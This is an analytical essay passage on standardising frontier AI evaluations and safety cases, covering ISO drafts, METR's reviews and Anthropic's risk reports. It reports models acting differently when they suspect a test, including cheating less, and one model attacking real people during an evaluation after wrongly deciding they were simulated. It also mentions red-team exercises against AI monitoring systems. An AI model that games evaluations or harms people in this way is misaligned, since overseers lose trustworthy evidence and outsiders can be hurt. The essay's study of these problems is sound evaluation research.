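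The catalogue worked as a process standard should, by making the developers look for problems they might otherwise have missed. But this was one system, the researchers assessed their own work, and they covered only two of the catalogue's six subjects. Autischer and colleagues also found that technical testing exposed reliability problems that a document review alone could have missed. A process standard is therefore much more useful if it requires the provider to test the system and show the results, even when the committee cannot agree on a passing score.

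## Can standards for AI evaluations avoid the same fate?

Advanced AI models may have very different abilities by the time a standard for evaluating them comes out. Most drafts now under way deal with this by covering how to plan, run and document a test. None of their published scopes includes a score at which a developer should hold a model back, so they resemble the process standards that JTC 21 and SC 42 have managed to finish.

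### The drafts and their authors

The main international series on testing AI is ISO/IEC TS 42119. SC 42 is writing parts of it with SC 7, the ISO/IEC subcommittee for software engineering. The four parts in the table are all Technical Specifications, not full standards.

| Part | Subject | First registered | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Not stated | Published on 3 November 2025 |
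| 3 | Verification and validation analysis | 10 November 2022, under another number | Second final draft, not yet published in August 2026 |
| 7 | Red teaming | 15 April 2025 | Still at the first project stage in August 2026 |
| 8 | Quality of text-based generative AI | Not stated | First project stage, with a working group draft |

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025) applies an existing series on software testing to AI. Testers list a system's risks, then choose and document tests to match, including checks on the data and the model. The contents page has no section on dangerous abilities, such as writing malware. An evaluator of advanced models would learn how to organise the work from it, but not which tasks to set.

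Part 3 has been harder to finish. ISO/IEC registered a project with the same title and scope in November 2022. National bodies voted on a final draft between July and September 2025, and in October it went back to the committee. The catalogue entry from ISO/IEC (2025) does not give a reason. ISO/IEC registered a second version for approval in February 2026, and ISO/IEC (2026) still listed it as a draft in August, 45 months after the first registration. The 2025 draft has about seven pages on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a system's properties, and about one page on evaluation. Benchmarking is in an annex that contains no requirements.

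Part 7 covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would. According to ISO/IEC, it will give guidance on identifying risks and ways to attack the system, planning and running the exercise, and reporting the findings. Under ISO's new rules, it must reach its final vote by April 2028, with no extension.

Singapore proposed Part 8, with a focus on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, according to SmartCitiesWorld's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing genAI systems*. ISO/IEC's scope for Part 8 treats safety as one aspect of quality. Part 8 builds on Part 7, which covers red teaming, so a delay to Part 7 could delay both. Part 8 also covers only systems that take in text prompts and produce text. That scope is a poor fit for agents, which carry out long tasks using other software and which developers increasingly deploy. Part 7 should stay relevant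 longer because its scope is not tied to any type of AI system.

In the United States, the standards and measurement agency NIST has tried to speed up the start of the process with "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it prepares with input from outside groups and then offers to standards bodies. Testing and evaluation is one of the subjects they cover. Britain did something similar when it took a complete cyber security code to ETSI. In January 2026 NIST also released a draft of voluntary practices for running automated benchmarks on language models. Both efforts deal with how to test and leave others to decide what result counts as a pass.

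Governments have also set up AI security institutes, which test advanced models and belong to an international network that has run joint tests. The institutes don't publish formal standards, but their software can have a similar effect, since two laboratories that run the same tasks with the same tools can compare their results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shares a testing toolkit called Inspect and announced in June 2026 that it was making more of its research software public.

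Independent evaluators have also begun to write rules for their own work. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside an AI company and test specific safety claims, such as the claim that monitoring software covers every place where the company uses its own agents. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI.

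The EU's code for general-purpose AI is the only one of these texts backed by a law. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to state-of-the-art evaluations, a serious effort to draw out the model's abilities and, in most cases, independent outside testing. The code does not prescribe a benchmark, and each company defines the level of risk it will accept.

### Eight months for a benchmark, three years for a standard

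In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched *ARC-AGI-3*, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments. People could solve every environment, while the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%. ARC Prize verified the result, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

Suppose a committee had started work on launch day, under ISO's 36-month limit, and had chosen a score of 50% on ARC-AGI-3 as the threshold for requiring extra safeguards. Its final vote could come as late as March 2029, 28 months after the first perfect score.

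A climbing-rope standard doesn't have this problem because climbers are no heavier than they were when the committee chose its 80-kilogram test mass, whereas the abilities of AI models keep changing. A test of dangerous abilities is also most useful while models fail it, since failure is some evidence that a model can't do the harmful thing. Once every leading model passes, the test no longer provides that evidence or shows which model is more dangerous, so evaluators need a harder one.

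A standard can still contain rules for replacing tests. For instance, it could require evaluators to retire a task set when leading models solve nearly all of it or when the answers have leaked into training data, and to run the old and new sets side by side for a while to compare the results. The EU code's phrase "state of the art" has a similar effect, because the duty becomes stricter as methods improve. But a company and a regulator can disagree about what the state of the art is, and the phrase won't help them settle it.

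### Which parts of an evaluation could a committee settle now?

The parts of an evaluation become outdated at different rates. The judgements in the table follow from the earlier record, in which committees agreed on duties and methods more easily than on pass marks.

| Part of the evaluation | Ready for a standard? | What the standard could contain |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Yes | The harm in view, and the ability or tendency under test |
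| Task set | Only the rules for making and replacing one | Checks for leaked answers, human comparisons, retirement |
| Effort to draw out full ability | Partly | Disclosure of tools, attempts and computing budget |
| Statistics | Yes | How to count runs, group related tasks and state uncertainty |
| Reporting | Yes | Model version, set-up, refusals and failed runs |
| Access for outsiders | Yes, if developers agree | Time, model versions, internal information, control of the final text |
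| Threshold for action | No | A duty to name one in advance and to say who chose it |

Elicitation is evaluators' term for the effort to draw out a model's full ability. It includes the instructions, the software tools and the number of attempts, and it can change a result greatly. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but 70.3% on the standard set-up. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Either company can therefore claim the better result, depending on the set-up.

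For a safety test, a set-up adapted to the model is often more informative, because a criminal who wants to use the model for hacking will adapt the tools too. A committee can't specify the best set-up for a model that doesn't exist yet, but it could require evaluators to disclose what they tried and to keep trying until more effort brings little improvement. People could still disagree about how little improvement justifies stopping.

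Disclosing how an evaluation was run, including the number of attempts, is useful even without an agreed procedure. If a model completes a hacking task in 10% of independent attempts, the chance that it succeeds at least once in ten is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. In fifty attempts it is over 99%. Two laboratories could therefore correctly report 10% and 99% for the same model on the same task, if one reported the success rate per attempt and the other the chance of at least one success in fifty.

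The way outcomes are counted can also change an evaluation's results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which a second AI model plays the user and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. One test can have several branches, so the researchers count an outcome in three ways: in the last branch, in any branch, or as an average over all branches. If a model misbehaves in one of four branches in each of 100 tests, but never in the last branch, the three methods give 0%, 100% and 25%. If every company reports all three numbers, none has much reason to fight over which to use, so a committee could settle this kind of detail quickly.

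Access is harder because the developer controls it. In November, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, published its assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research. Under an unpaid agreement, METR relied on access to the model through Anthropic's API, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final version. The summary opens with a note on these terms so readers can judge how independent it is. A standard could require every evaluator to publish such a note, but it couldn't make developers offer better terms.

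The evaluators also need enough time to use whatever access they have. Some testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release and that computing costs were limiting their work, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). A minimum testing period would be easy to write into a standard and to check. Developers racing to release models would probably resist it more than any requirement about statistics, because each extra week of testing can delay a product.

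### When a model suspects a test

An evaluation of a model's tendencies, such as whether it would sabotage work it dislikes, is only useful if the model behaves the same way outside the test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness".

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Some were weakening faster than AISI had expected, according to the accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of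 thought.

In a study published in April, Souly and colleagues explain how AISI measured this awareness in earlier models. Each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and got tasks it could quietly sabotage, such as preparing data to make another model less inclined to protect itself. Another AI model generated the user's messages and the software tools' outputs. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type of task, whether the work threatened to replace the model, and whether the model worked alone.

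They then measured awareness in two ways. For the unprompted measure, an AI model searched the transcripts for mentions of a test, and people reviewed the passages it flagged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. For the prompted measure, the researchers either showed a model two transcripts and asked which was more likely to come from a test, or questioned it directly at the end of a session.

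The prompted measure needed examples of real use for comparison, so the researchers took records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and ran the same everyday tasks through their simulator. The models could hardly tell the real sessions from the simulated ones. The best model chose correctly 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But the models still rated the sabotage scenarios as more test-like than real work, so imitating the software realistically wasn't enough when the task itself was suspicious.

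That is less damaging if the same suspicious tasks also turn up in real use. Souly and colleagues point out that a model would then suspect a test there too, so its behaviour in the laboratory would still be a fair guide to real use. But evaluators most want to know about rare, high-stakes situations, for which there may be no real sessions to compare with.

The rate depends on the scenario and the definition as well as the model, so the rise from 36% to 96% is not a clean measure of a trend. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 put the rate at 43%. That figure counts transcripts in which the model's internal activity linked the idea of a test to an actual choice, whereas AISI's counts any consideration of a test. A standard definition would at least let readers compare the next two models.

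### Does suspicion change behaviour?

The evidence is mixed. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises work by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which models misbehaved more after researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested. Anthropic found the same when it suppressed the internal activity linked to that awareness. In these cases, the ordinary test results made the models look better than they were.

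*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment that supports the same conclusion for one model. The experiment used a task with a tempting shortcut and added a single line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line added, Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, but any evaluator could easily repeat it.

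Other results suggest a weaker effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models often said they were being tested but behaved much the same anyway. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected a test and 39% of the other hazardous episodes. This is only a correlation, and some episodes may have been both more obviously artificial and easier to refuse. In one episode, the model went ahead with a hazardous pour after deciding that the evaluation probably called for it.

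Suspicion can also make behaviour worse, because a model may conclude that nothing it does in a simulation has consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark for measuring evaluation awareness, describes this risk alongside the more familiar one. AISI encountered it in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5, during a hacking evaluation, attempted a supply-chain attack (one that reaches its victims through software they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people.

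Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is sensible because a model that wrongly decides it is in a simulation can do real damage. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test. If a model raises the possibility of a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs don't mention one, and by the 3/*n* rule a perfect record in those 40 is still compatible with a failure rate of about 7%. Even those runs are doubtful, because a model may recognise a test without writing it down.

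Volkswagen caused a comparable problem with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. Investigators eventually identified the software, and the EU added emissions tests on public roads. Evaluators of AI models have no equivalent code to look for, since developers don't usually program the behaviour in deliberately. Testing a model in real use would also mean releasing a possibly dangerous model, which the evaluation is supposed to avoid.

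Tests of ability suffer less from this problem than tests of tendencies, at least when the model succeeds. A model that breaks into a practice network has shown that it can, even if it suspected it was being tested. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have held back or the evaluator may not have tried hard enough. A standard could therefore treat success as firm evidence of ability much sooner than it could treat failure as reassuring.

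A standard for testing a model's tendencies could require evaluators to report how often the model raised the possibility of a test, and to repeat some runs with and without an obvious sign of one. It should also allow them to give no verdict, which a pass/fail certificate would not. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

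### The experts and the developers are somewhere else

Most of the people who test advanced models work outside SC 42, although the committee has plenty of experts. More than 250 experts from over 35 national bodies were expected at its Singapore plenary, according to SmartCitiesWorld. Outside the committee, AISI had studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

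Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 people who write or use AI standards for *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, and concluded that relations between the standards bodies and the security institutes appeared weak. However, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks, have formal links to the ISO/IEC committees. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the standards process, over twice as long as scores on ARC-AGI-3 took to rise from under 1% to 100%.

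Evaluators may have even less time for committees once the companies in the White House accord start hiring outside auditors. An evaluation standard would also need skilled drafters, as JTC 21's standards did. Having a few drafters visit the institutes would be more efficient than having the institutes' engineers spend 18 months learning committee procedure.

Developers have been just as reluctant to join. Interviewees told Roberts and Ziosi that several advanced AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent from standards work. These companies have no tradition of taking part, and their products, unlike internet equipment, work without a shared standard. Some do work with outside evaluators, though. Anthropic gave METR access to a model before release, and OpenAI is running the pilot with Apollo. An evaluation standard that ignored these arrangements would miss most of the available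 experience, but copying them unchanged would let each developer keep its present terms.

Interests are likely to conflict over some parts of an evaluation more than others. A developer loses little if a standard defines a confidence interval. But it may miss a launch date if the standard requires six weeks of outside testing, or lose a sale if a stronger test set-up reveals a dangerous ability that a weaker one missed. Clauses on outside testing and test set-up would attract hundreds of comments if they followed the pattern of the European risk management standard.

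### Should committees leave the details to faster groups?

Roberts and Ziosi propose that standards bodies handle "trailing-edge" issues, where good practice is well established, through high-level rules on process and management. Security institutes and industry groups would handle "leading-edge" issues by writing detailed specifications, such as the benchmarks to run at a given stage. Roberts and Ziosi use "specification" broadly, to include more than the Technical Specifications that ISO and IEC publish.

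Their main argument is that ISO is too slow. Drafting by consensus takes years, and if ISO hurried, it would lose the careful procedure that gives its documents their authority and still be slower than an institute. Standards for products like shipping containers need no further rules below them because they can give the dimensions, but a standard for evaluating AI models can't be that exact for long, so somebody has to maintain the details separately.

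Roberts and Ziosi reject the further step of bypassing ISO altogether, as engineers did when they wrote the internet's standards at the IETF. They argue that companies needed those standards to connect their products, but have less reason to write strict safety standards without outside pressure. Governments already know how to refer to ISO standards in law, and certifiers know how to audit them.

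The interviews were about fairness in language models, which limits how far the argument applies to tests for dangerous abilities. Standards bodies struggle with fairness partly because countries disagree about what it means. Countries disagree less about whether helping a stranger build a biological weapon is bad, so an international committee might find it easier to agree on questions that test for that ability. But the argument about speed is stronger for dangerous abilities, because a test of them can go out of date within months.

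The serious objection is that the faster groups lack legitimacy. AISI answers to one government, independent evaluators depend on developers for access, and industry groups answer to their member companies. If a standard required whatever tests such a group recommended, the group would be writing rules for people who had no say in them. Some of the civil society representatives Roberts and Ziosi interviewed were already sceptical of NIST-style consultations on early drafts, and thought only full participation gave them real influence.

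More groups also produce more documents. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) refers to a collection of over 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and says companies are unsure which ones to follow. Having so many standards makes it easier for a company to forum shop, or choose whichever body has the most convenient rules. Evaluators would then have a reason to compete for developers' cooperation by asking less of them.

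The formal committees are a weaker alternative than the objection assumes, because members with a vote don't always have influence. SC 42 had 45 participating countries when Roberts and Ziosi wrote, but members from poorer countries often abstained. ISO and IEC can also adopt an outside group's text through a faster procedure. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this procedure involves less scrutiny, which could let companies capture the resulting standard. A test from a government institute that publishes its methods and mistakes may well deserve more trust than a committee compromise that outsiders cannot trace.

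Much depends on how the high-level standard refers to the detailed one. ISO and IEC documents can cite another document with a date, in which case only that edition applies, or without one, in which case the latest edition applies. A dated reference to an institute's test set lets every country examine the text before it votes, but the test may be obsolete by the time the standard appears. An undated reference keeps the test current, but it also lets the institute change the requirements without anyone's approval. A reasonable compromise would be an undated reference on the condition that the institute publishes and explains each change, answers objections, and declares who pays for its work. The committee could then review the institute every year or two instead of reviewing individual tests.

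Neither the institutes nor the committees in this arrangement have the authority to decide how capable a model may become before its developer must stop or add safeguards. An institute can measure whether a model completes a hacking task, and a committee can require the developer to publish a limit in advance. But under the EU code, the developer still chooses the limit. A government that wanted a common limit would have to set it by law, as the Commission did for HIV tests.

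## Can standards for safety cases avoid the same fate?

Standards for safety cases already exist, so a committee would not have to invent one for AI. Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and military aircraft for decades. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The standards from this work explain how to set out an argument that a system is safe, but mostly leave readers to decide whether the argument is good enough.

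### What the existing standards require

The most general standard is ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), which engineers usually call 15026-2. It covers assurance cases, a broader category that includes arguments about security or reliability as well as safety. Each case must include a claim, the context in which it applies, the evidence, and the inferences that connect the evidence to the claim. The standard doesn't prescribe a diagram or layout, or set requirements for the quality of the contents.

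Its definition of an assurance case is much stricter than its rules. The case must provide a "convincing and sound argument", and a note defines a sound argument as one that is logically valid and has only true premises. If a premise turns out to be false, the document was never an assurance case under this definition, however carefully its author followed the format. An auditor can check the format on the day the developer submits the case, but may not learn that a premise was false until something goes wrong.

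ISO/IEC (2011) published the first edition in February 2011, also without requirements on quality. The second came out in November 2022, nine months before its due date according to the ISO/IEC/IEEE catalogue entry, so the committee could evidently agree on names for the parts of an argument.

The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) turns an argument into a diagram, with claims in rectangles, evidence in circles, and arrows connecting each claim to its support. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, records that users in universities and industry agreed on the first version between 2007 and 2011. Agreeing on the notation took four years even though engineers had used it since the 1990s. Only the standard's definition of the notation is binding, and its advice on reviewing an argument, including how to spot "leaps of faith",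 is guidance.

UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles, is the closest of the three to what an AI standard would need. UL, an American safety organisation, released a public draft in October 2019 and published the standard in April 2020. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, was the main author, so the voting committee had a full text to work from. UL 4600 requires developers to write a safety case and gives long lists of topics to address, such as faulty sensors and missed maintenance. Someone independent of the development team checks the case against the lists.

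| Standard | History | What it requires | What it leaves to the reader or assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15026-2 | Published in 2011, revised in 2022 | Defined parts and a set structure | Whether the evidence is sufficient |
| GSN | Drafted 2007–2011, revised in 2018 and 2021 | Correct use of symbols and links | Whether the argument is convincing |
| UL 4600 | Published in 2020, revised in 2022 and 2023 | A safety case that addresses the listed topics | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

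UL 4600 sets no maximum crash rate and no pass mark for road tests, so an assessor can confirm that a safety case covers everything it should without deciding whether the vehicle is safe enough to drive. Leaving out those thresholds probably helped the drafters finish the standard quickly, as it did with EN 18286.

### A short safety case for an AI model

Suppose a developer wants to publish a small programming model that anyone can download and modify. The developer has to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability, and its main claim is that, for twelve months after release, the model will not enable an unskilled person to break into a typical company's network.

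The developer can test one step instead of a whole attack, as long as every attack includes that step. If neither the model nor an unskilled user can do it, the attack fails. The developer picks the step of taking over an administrator's account, which gives control of other users' machines, and builds a practice network to test it.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Every serious attack needs an administrator's account | Records of past break-ins, checked by security specialists | An attack that reaches the data another way |
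| The practice network is no harder than a real one | Comparison with real networks, and trials with human testers | Many real companies turn out to have weaker defences |
| The model cannot take over the account | No success in 300 independent attempts | A single success in a later test |
| The model did not hold back | Testers retrained it on similar tasks, and it still failed | Retraining that missed a hidden ability |
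| Outsiders can't get much more out of it than the testers did | Testers used the best public tools and the retrained version | Better tools or training methods after release |

The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the wording of the main claim. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 failed attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 1% per attempt. At a 1% rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. To show that 100 attempts have less than a 1% chance of succeeding, the developer would need about 30,000 failed attempts in testing. Developers can't use either figure properly in a safety case unless they state how many times an attacker might try.

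The last sub-claim is the most likely to fail. The other four are about the model and networks as they are now, but this one is a prediction about what thousands of strangers will do with the model over a year. Changing the set-up alone can raise a model's score a lot, as GPT-6.2 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The developer also can't recall the model once people have downloaded it, so an alarm after six months would come too late.

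A standard could build in a margin by making the test easier than the real task. For instance, testers could tell the model which account to attack and which weakness to use. If the model still fails, a moderately better tool is less likely to overturn the result. But nobody knows how much help in a test corresponds to a year of progress in tools, so reviewers could still disagree about whether the margin is wide enough.

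### What could a standard settle?

A standard could settle the form of a safety case fairly soon, because an AI version of 15026-2 would mainly need to add a few compulsory entries, such as the exact model version, the attacker's assumed skill and budget, and the date or event that makes the case expire. Developers would have little reason to oppose these, because filling them in doesn't prevent a release.

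The review procedure would be harder to agree on, since it affects what a developer has to reveal. The standard would have to specify who may review a case, what evidence reviewers see, how they grade it, and whether the developer can stop them from publishing. But these are duties, and committees have agreed on duties before, even when it took more than a thousand comments.

Deciding how much evidence is enough is hardest, partly because nobody has a reliable way to combine doubts about the separate claims. Suppose a reviewer is 95% confident in each of the five sub-claims above, all of which have to be true. If the doubts are unrelated, the reviewer should be about 77% confident that all five hold, and would have to be 99.8% confident in each to be 99% confident in the whole argument. If the doubts are related, the 77% figure could instead be anywhere from 75% to 95%. Some clearly are related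 in this example, because two sub-claims rest on the same retraining experiment.

Researchers have proposed many formulas for calculating confidence in a safety case. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed them in 2017 and showed that they could give implausible results. They found little evidence that working engineers could trust any of the formulas in practice. A committee that required a confidence score would therefore get a number from every developer without knowing what the numbers meant.

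Even a perfect formula would not settle how much risk to accept. In some older industries, a public authority has answered that question. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has treated a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as roughly the most that a member of the public should bear from an industrial activity. A plant operator can estimate its plant's risk from the failure rates of pumps and valves. An AI developer has no comparable record for estimating the yearly risk of a catastrophe, so a reviewer who adopted the same limit could not tell whether a safety case met it.

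### How companies argue for safety today

The UK AI Security Institute has published templates and outlines that developers can adapt. One from November 2024, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, is for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. The argument starts with the possible harms, moves to tasks that represent them, and then presents the test results. The worked case above has the same general structure. Such a template saves drafting time and makes two developers' cases easier to compare, but a developer still has to choose the tasks and defend the threshold.

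The EU's code for general-purpose AI includes something close to a safety case, though it doesn't use the term. Companies that sign its safety chapter commit to sending the Commission's AI Office a model report when they put one of the most advanced models on the market. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, describe the safety margins, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. The last requirement would be useful in any standard because it makes companies name the assumption they are most worried about. Companies only have to publish a summary, and only where this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so outsiders may never be able to judge the arguments.

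Anthropic has published the most detailed arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own actions was very low but not fully negligible. The company described the exercise as practice for future obligations under its safety policy. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) is 186 pages long and also covers automated research and chemical and biological weapons.

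Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) is organised much like a formal safety case. One of its eight numbered claims is that severe misalignment across many situations is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four sub-claims support it, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the actual training process, and tests of the models' behaviour. Each is only that the problem is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

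Several moderate pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion, but only if they don't fail together. Suppose each of four checks would catch a badly misaligned model four times out of five and never raise a false alarm. Someone who began with even odds would put the chance of misalignment at about 0.2% after four independent passes. If a single weakness could defeat all the checks, four passes would be no stronger evidence than one, and the chance would still be about 17%. One such weakness, which Anthropic lists among its limitations, is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The four lines of evidence don't all depend on tests of the newest models, so their combined strength presumably falls between these two cases.

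### Right conclusion, weak argument

In October 2026, METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July. METR based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards or the alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

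So METR and Anthropic reached the same conclusion for different reasons. If the next model is much more capable, METR's main reason for agreeing would no longer hold, while Anthropic could submit nearly the same argument again. A standard that recorded only whether the reviewer accepted the conclusion would leave out this difference.

The other 2026 reviews follow a similar pattern. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by Claude Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but found several supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but judged the evidence inadequate to show this. In November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again accepted that the risk had been low, but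 thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

In both March and May, METR relied partly on the fact that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks or months without a major incident or credible reports that it had automated a dangerous field of research. That is reasonable evidence, but no developer can include it in a safety case written before release. A reviewer deciding before release might have rejected the same argument. In May, METR wrote that, on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

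METR's way of grading could serve as a draft for a standard. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* grades the information and the reasoning behind each main claim separately, then records whether METR agrees with the claim. For the claim that catastrophe was very unlikely, METR graded the information "sufficient" and the reasoning "significant issue(s)", and recorded "agree".

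The scheme's grade for reasoning depends partly on what the reviewer happens to know, a flaw that a committee should fix. METR reserves its worst grade, "critical", for problems that make it disagree with the conclusion, and it explained that some issues might have earned that grade without the outside evidence. It would be clearer to grade the developer's argument on its own evidence first, then give the reviewer's overall opinion.

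METR also published two versions of the May review, one based on Anthropic's original report and one that accounted for expected corrections. It recommended the first. The second version reports no problem with how Anthropic presented its evidence, and only an appendix explains the mistake METR had found in the summary of the main evidence.

### Do authors only look for good news?

That evidence was an internal survey of 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Its opening line described it as a main input for "ruling out or in" a higher level of precautions, and the most important question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". The most reassuring answer available was a chance below 50%, so someone who believed the chance was 40% could honestly choose it.

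Anthropic asked the five people who initially gave more worrying answers to clarify what they meant, but did not ask the people whose answers were reassuring. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think anyone had applied strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Even without pressure, rechecking only the worrying answers can make the result more reassuring but not more worrying.

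Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that people asked to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and neglect evidence that it isn't. She wanted analysts to set out to show how the system could be unsafe instead.

The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, after a safety case had missed the danger of fuel near a hot pipe. Charles Haddon-Cave, a lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing the case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for about thirty years. The contractor had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

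METR's reliance on weeks of use without incident is uncomfortably similar to that assumption. METR's reasoning is better, because METR states openly how much depends on this evidence. A model that could automate a whole field of research would also probably attract attention, whereas a dangerous pipe can go unnoticed until it starts a fire. But a model hiding its aims could have a clean record too, so the record is weaker evidence about misalignment than about ability.

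Defenders of safety cases reply that the bias comes from people, not the format. An engineer working through a checklist can also look for easy ways to tick the boxes, and a written argument at least gives critics something definite to attack. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended making them shorter and easier to understand, and renaming them "risk cases" so that authors would think about danger first.

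Another reply is to make criticism part of the document. The 2021 version of GSN has symbols for recording a challenge to a claim and the response to it, but a diagram can be valid without them. Requiring a separate team to write the case against release would be more effective. Two three-week adversarial exercises at AI companies have each uncovered several new vulnerabilities. In the first, according to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee attacked some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own agents. In the second, one employee each from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring system.

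There is little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. In a 2017 report for NASA, David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They identified seven claimed benefits, with evidence for and against each. Their findings help explain how safety cases might improve safety, but can't show whether systems with them fail less often. A fair comparison would be difficult, because the industries that require safety cases also tend to have stricter regulators and more experienced engineers.

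### Too few reviewers, and too close

If a standard required independent review, there would immediately be too few reviewers. METR lists five reviews of developers' risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, beginning with its own *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and all five concern Anthropic. Even METR couldn't properly examine one assumption in the May case, that AI research would be an early warning for other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Reviewing a case that covers several dangers would require specialists from different fields.

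Reviews are also slow compared with the pace of releases. METR began its official May review on 6 March and published it nine weeks later. The review covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, but not the newer Claude Mythos Preview. Money is probably not the main constraint, since METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Trained people are harder to find quickly, and companies will be looking for auditors at the same time under the White House accord.

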